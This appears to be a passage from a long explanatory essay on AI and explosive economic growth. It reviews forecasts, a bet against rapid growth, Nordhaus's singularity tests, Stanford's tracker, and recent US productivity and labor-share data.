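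Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so we can learn little from past growth about where the ceiling is. He also points out that AI researchers could become better as well as more numerous, and better ones would speed up research without more of them working at once. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he considers forecasts of its timing incomplete.

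### Current forecasts, and a bet

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas make the broadest case against an early growth explosion. They agree that standard theory allows one and expect AI's abilities to keep improving rapidly, but they doubt that growth in rich countries will exceed 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be a great change, since growth of 4.7% a year doubles an economy in 15 years. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

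Double-digit growth, they argue, requires five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of shifting their money to personal services, scarce physical goods and other things that machines can't fully provide.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
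- Automated research makes technology itself grow explosively.

The first two repeat the weak-links argument, and the fifth is open to the objections about scarce ideas and crowded research. Most growth models leave out the third and fourth and assume that the economy uses whatever it can produce.

The fifth may not be necessary, at least for a few years of rapid growth. In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, which run to 2030. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. Faster research adds less than one percent to labor productivity in all three. Almost all of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from AI doing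 existing work, even with σ at 0.5.

The paper does not assign probabilities to these scenarios. Its model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce a singularity. When Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI and put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

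Experts are also cautious about growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted major progress in AI but growth similar to today's. When asked to assume extremely rapid progress by 2030, they predicted growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Bank and consultancy forecasts from the first years of generative AI were modest too. In one from Tom Cunningham's collection, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), AI adds 7% to world output over ten years, or about 0.7% a year.

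Moll and Imas dispute much higher growth figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* suggests 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | When |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue | 2.5% | 2075 |
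| Expert survey, if AI advances extremely fast | 3.5% | 2050 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | next 10–15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, everything improves like computers | 9.6% | 2040 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | no date |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% | 2030 |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% | 2040 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | the decade ahead |
| Douglas, as Moll and Imas read him | 100% | 2030s |

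Some of those who disagree have bet money against explosive growth. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho win if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, never grows by 15% or more within a year before the end of 2033. They have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession cannot decide the bet. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics later count AI systems.

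At odds of four to one, Moll and Ho come out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is below 20%. The bet tests the most dramatic forecasts, not the 4–5% baseline. Moll and Ho would still win the bet if seven years of 10% growth nearly doubled American incomes and proved the baseline far too low.

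## Do economic data show a singularity approaching?

Nordhaus wanted a "running scoreboard" to show whether an economy was stagnating, growing steadily or accelerating. The figures below come from the January 2017 draft of his paper, and most of their data end between 2012 and 2015. His 2021 article uses the same six tests of production. In its opening pages, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he gives the "tentative conclusion" that the singularity is not near and says the tests can provide early warning. His published data files (2021) date from 2014 to 2019, so the article also relies on evidence from before ChatGPT.

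### What consumers buy

Shifts in spending cannot produce a singularity in Nordhaus's model, but they can speed growth up or slow it down. If people spend a larger share of their money on goods whose prices fall quickly, the fastest-improving sectors make up more of the economy. To test whether this happens, Nordhaus compared changes in relative prices with changes in spending shares across 89 categories of US consumer spending, using records that begin in 1929.

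Over all periods combined, a category whose relative price fell by 10% lost about 2% of its share of spending. People buy more of what becomes cheaper, but not enough to keep its share from falling. This is the Baumol effect, and it has lowered the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Information technology is a partial exception. Six categories, including internet access and computers, took a rising combined share of spending while their prices fell. Much of the rise came from internet access, whose share grew by about 25% a year between 1990 and 2012, while the share spent on photographic and video equipment fell.

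### Six tests of production

Growth diverges in Nordhaus's model only if σ is above 1, so his first test estimates σ between capital and labor in American business from 1948 to 2014. Capital became more plentiful relative to labor, and its share of income rose slightly. One explanation is that firms substitute capital for labor easily, which gives a σ of about 1.1. Another is that new technology steadily favored capital, which gives a σ of about 0.7. The data fit both explanations, and the published estimates he cites also fall on both sides of 1, so he calls the result ambiguous.

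He also estimated σ between information capital and other kinds of capital by comparing the price of each type with its share of the capital stock. For information-processing equipment, the estimate was 1.57 for 1929–2015 but only 0.71 for 2000–2015. Computers kept getting cheaper after 2000, but firms did not buy enough extra computers to keep up the equipment's share. For software, σ stayed above 1, at 1.25.

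The second test, rising productivity growth, is clearly negative. TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.

Nordhaus looks at firms that buy computers to test whether official statistics miss much of what computers have contributed. If the statistics understate how much computers have improved, an airline that installs them will seem to produce more from the same inputs, and its measured TFP will accelerate. He finds no general acceleration outside the computer industry between 1987 and 2014, so this test is negative too.

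The check cannot detect improvements in phones and other products that people buy for themselves, which make up about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculates that missing improvements of 10% a year in these products would understate productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points, but the correct figure is 0.25 percentage points (10% of 2.5%). An error of that size would matter when TFP grows by 1% a year, though it would not hide anything like a singularity.

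Another test is whether capital is growing ever faster relative to output. Adjusted for quality, the ratio of capital to output fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990 and by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. The stock of information-processing equipment did grow faster than output, but it was too small to raise the overall ratio. The test is weak, however, because in Nordhaus's model output becomes proportional to quality-adjusted capital once capital dominates production, so the ratio levels off just as growth accelerates.

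The two positive results are for capital's share of income and information capital's share of the total capital stock. Capital's share of income rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and almost 0.5 points a year after 2000. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, together rose from 4.6% of the capital stock in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. About four fifths of that increase came before 1990.

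### The extrapolation to 2100

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the capital share passes 80%. The share was roughly 40% in 2015. At the pace since 2000, 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in 85 years, or about 2100. Nordhaus's margin of 20 years either way is too narrow, because at the slower pace since 1990 the same rise would take 200 years. If information capital's share kept growing as it did in 1960–2012, it would take nearly 140 years to reach 80%.

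Newer figures hardly change the first date. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that labor received 63.9% of the output of American nonfarm businesses in early 2000. Labor's share had fallen to 53.0% by the third quarter of 2026, according to official data reported in *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026). Nordhaus's test counts the rest as capital income, so the capital share is now 47%. It has risen by about 0.41 percentage points a year since 2000 and would reach 80% around 2107 at that pace.

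The extrapolation also uses the wrong measure of capital. Nordhaus's model counts only information capital as capital and groups buildings, vehicles and everything else with labor, but his data on the capital share include all of them. The 80% threshold should be compared with information capital's share of income. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, computers receive only 3% of income, less than in 2000. On that measure, the economy is much further from the threshold and has been moving away from it. However, a straight-line extrapolation assumes that nothing will speed up, and whether something will is the question at issue.

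### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is the kind of scoreboard Nordhaus had in mind. It follows 12 US indicators, updates them monthly, and includes three of his six tests. The lab dropped σ and hidden productivity growth because it considers them too hard to measure regularly. It also dropped the capital-output ratio, which it thinks could rise or fall because each machine would produce more and more in an economy that grows by accumulating machines.

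| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford's reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising capital share | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating capital-output ratio | Negative | Not tracked |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | One strong, two mild |
| Productivity growth hidden by mismeasurement | Negative | Not tracked |

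The lab also tracks growth in output, energy use and electricity generation. Two of its other additions relate more closely to the mechanism in the growth models.

The first indicator is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so they demand a higher return, and more productive machines also raise the return on investment. Nordhaus's draft predicts that interest rates would instead fall to zero. But in his own equations the output of each machine keeps rising, which supports Stanford's view that rates would rise.

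The second is the network-adjusted capital share, the fraction of spending on a product that ends up with owners of capital across the whole supply chain. The measure includes suppliers because a computer factory may employ few people while its suppliers, and their suppliers, employ many. If the share reached 100% for some set of products, machines would be making those products, and the machines that make them, without human labor. Stanford tracks this share for electronics and for the industry where it is highest.

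To score an indicator, the lab estimates its trend and usual fluctuations from data that typically run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates thousands of paths on which the trend stopped in 2010, and compares the latest yearly average with them. A reading higher than 95% of the simulated values counts as strong evidence, and a reading higher than 80% to 95% of them counts as mild evidence. A reading in the bottom fifth counts as evidence against.

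In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. One of the strong indicators was software and research as a share of business capital. The mild ones were real interest rates, electricity generation and two other measures of information capital. The neutral ones included growth in output, labor productivity and total factor productivity, and both network-adjusted capital shares. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation".

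A rating of "strong" evidence can be misleading because the benchmark holds each trend flat after 2010, so an indicator that merely continues an old rise will eventually receive it. The capital share is an example. The lab notes that it continues its historical upward trend, but does not say that it has accelerated. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of 12 independent indicators would show mild or strong evidence by chance. Six is well above that, but three of the six measure information capital in different ways and so are not independent.

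### Why productivity looks both strong and weak

American labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 and has grown by 2.2% a year since then. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 it grew by 2.1%. This is a recovery rather than a break with the past, since the average since 1947 is also 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

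CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck, reports that labor productivity grew by roughly 2.5% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while utilization-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) grew by only 0.07%. Labor productivity, or output per hour, can rise because workers have more equipment or better skills, or because firms work their existing staff and machines harder. Utilization-adjusted TFP removes these effects as far as possible.

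Luck attributes most of the pickup in productivity growth to firms that kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and could then meet growing demand without hiring. If output grows by a steady 2.5% a year while growth in hours worked drops from 1.3% to zero, growth in output per hour rises from about 1.2% to 2.5% without any new technology. The actual change was similar, as growth in hours slowed by about 1.3 percentage points compared with 2013–2019 and output growth barely changed. In the technology boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year.

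Luck also found that the industries that had held on to the most surplus workers later had the sharpest slowdown in hours. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, predicted which industries would cut back on hours or become more productive.

This is good evidence that AI did not cause the pickup through 2024, when the industry data end. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because AI agents have become far more capable since then. A surplus of workers left over from 2021 should have run out by now, yet output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter of 2026 with almost no increase in hours worked. One quarter is weak evidence, but Luck's account would have difficulty explaining several more like it.

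Change has been much faster inside AI companies. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The 13% threshold for explosive growth in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues refers to tasks that AI has taken over from people in every part of the economy, so it is not comparable to Anthropic's figure, which covers work done under human supervision at one company. Anthropic's estimate also relies on ratings by its own models. If people still have to choose the projects and check the results, they may limit the pace of research however much of it Claude leads.

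### Could the tests miss a singularity?

Nordhaus tests for an acceleration that has already begun. But when every task is essential, growth may stay ordinary until machines do nearly all of them, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation. Trends from a period when machines could do only some of the work are therefore weak evidence of what would happen once they could do all of it.

Growth can also accelerate while the capital share stays flat, as Aghion, Jones and Jones show in a simulation. Automation raises the share by giving machines more tasks. Accumulating more machines lowers it when σ is below 1. If the two effects cancel out and the workforce is fixed, then

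growth of output = growth of technology + (share of tasks automated × growth of capital)

Suppose technology improves by 1% a year and capital grows about as fast as output. Growth is then 2% a year when machines do half of the tasks, 4% when they do three quarters and 10% when they do nine tenths. The capital share would not change, so someone watching only that measure would miss the acceleration.

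The tests can also give false alarms. A rising capital share is the clearest positive sign, but Nordhaus cites research suggesting that much of the rise comes from housing or measurement errors. The timing doesn't fit AI well either. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows labor's share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so more than half of the fall since 2000 happened before modern AI existed.

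Rising prices can explain labor's record-low share in the second quarter of 2026 more simply than automation can. The prices that businesses charged rose at an annual rate of 7.0%, while their labor costs per unit of output rose by only 1.3%. The difference went to profits and other nonlabor income, which would have lowered labor's share even if no firm had automated anything. Higher interest rates and electricity use also have many possible causes, such as government borrowing and electric cars.

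Robin Hanson, an economist who has long studied how machine intelligence might affect growth, treats the tests as evidence against one model in *Failed Singularity Model*. He counts four of six predictions as having the wrong sign and adds that the best estimates also put σ below 1. He seems to be counting from Nordhaus's earlier list of tests, which did not include σ. He does not conclude that a singularity is impossible, because other models could produce one, and he asks whether anyone can find a simple model that does so and fits the data better.

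The earlier list also included a test for wages, which should accelerate in Nordhaus's model but have not. Real hourly compensation rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This counts against Nordhaus's version of the singularity, but not against versions in which machines replace workers completely and wages stagnate.

Participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, disagreed about how much weight the tests deserve. One participant objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly recent data and depend on strong assumptions about how technology changes. They still accepted weak productivity growth and the slow rise of information capital as evidence against an early singularity. Based on such economic arguments alone, they would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but with a meaningful chance that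 it comes soon.

Using several indicators at once should help distinguish automation from other causes. Housing can raise the capital share, government borrowing can raise interest rates, and a hiring slowdown can raise output per hour. Widespread automation could raise all three along with TFP and the capital share of whole supply chains, which any one of the other causes is unlikely to do. So far, the indicators that have risen are mostly those with other plausible causes, while TFP growth and the network-adjusted capital shares have stayed flat.
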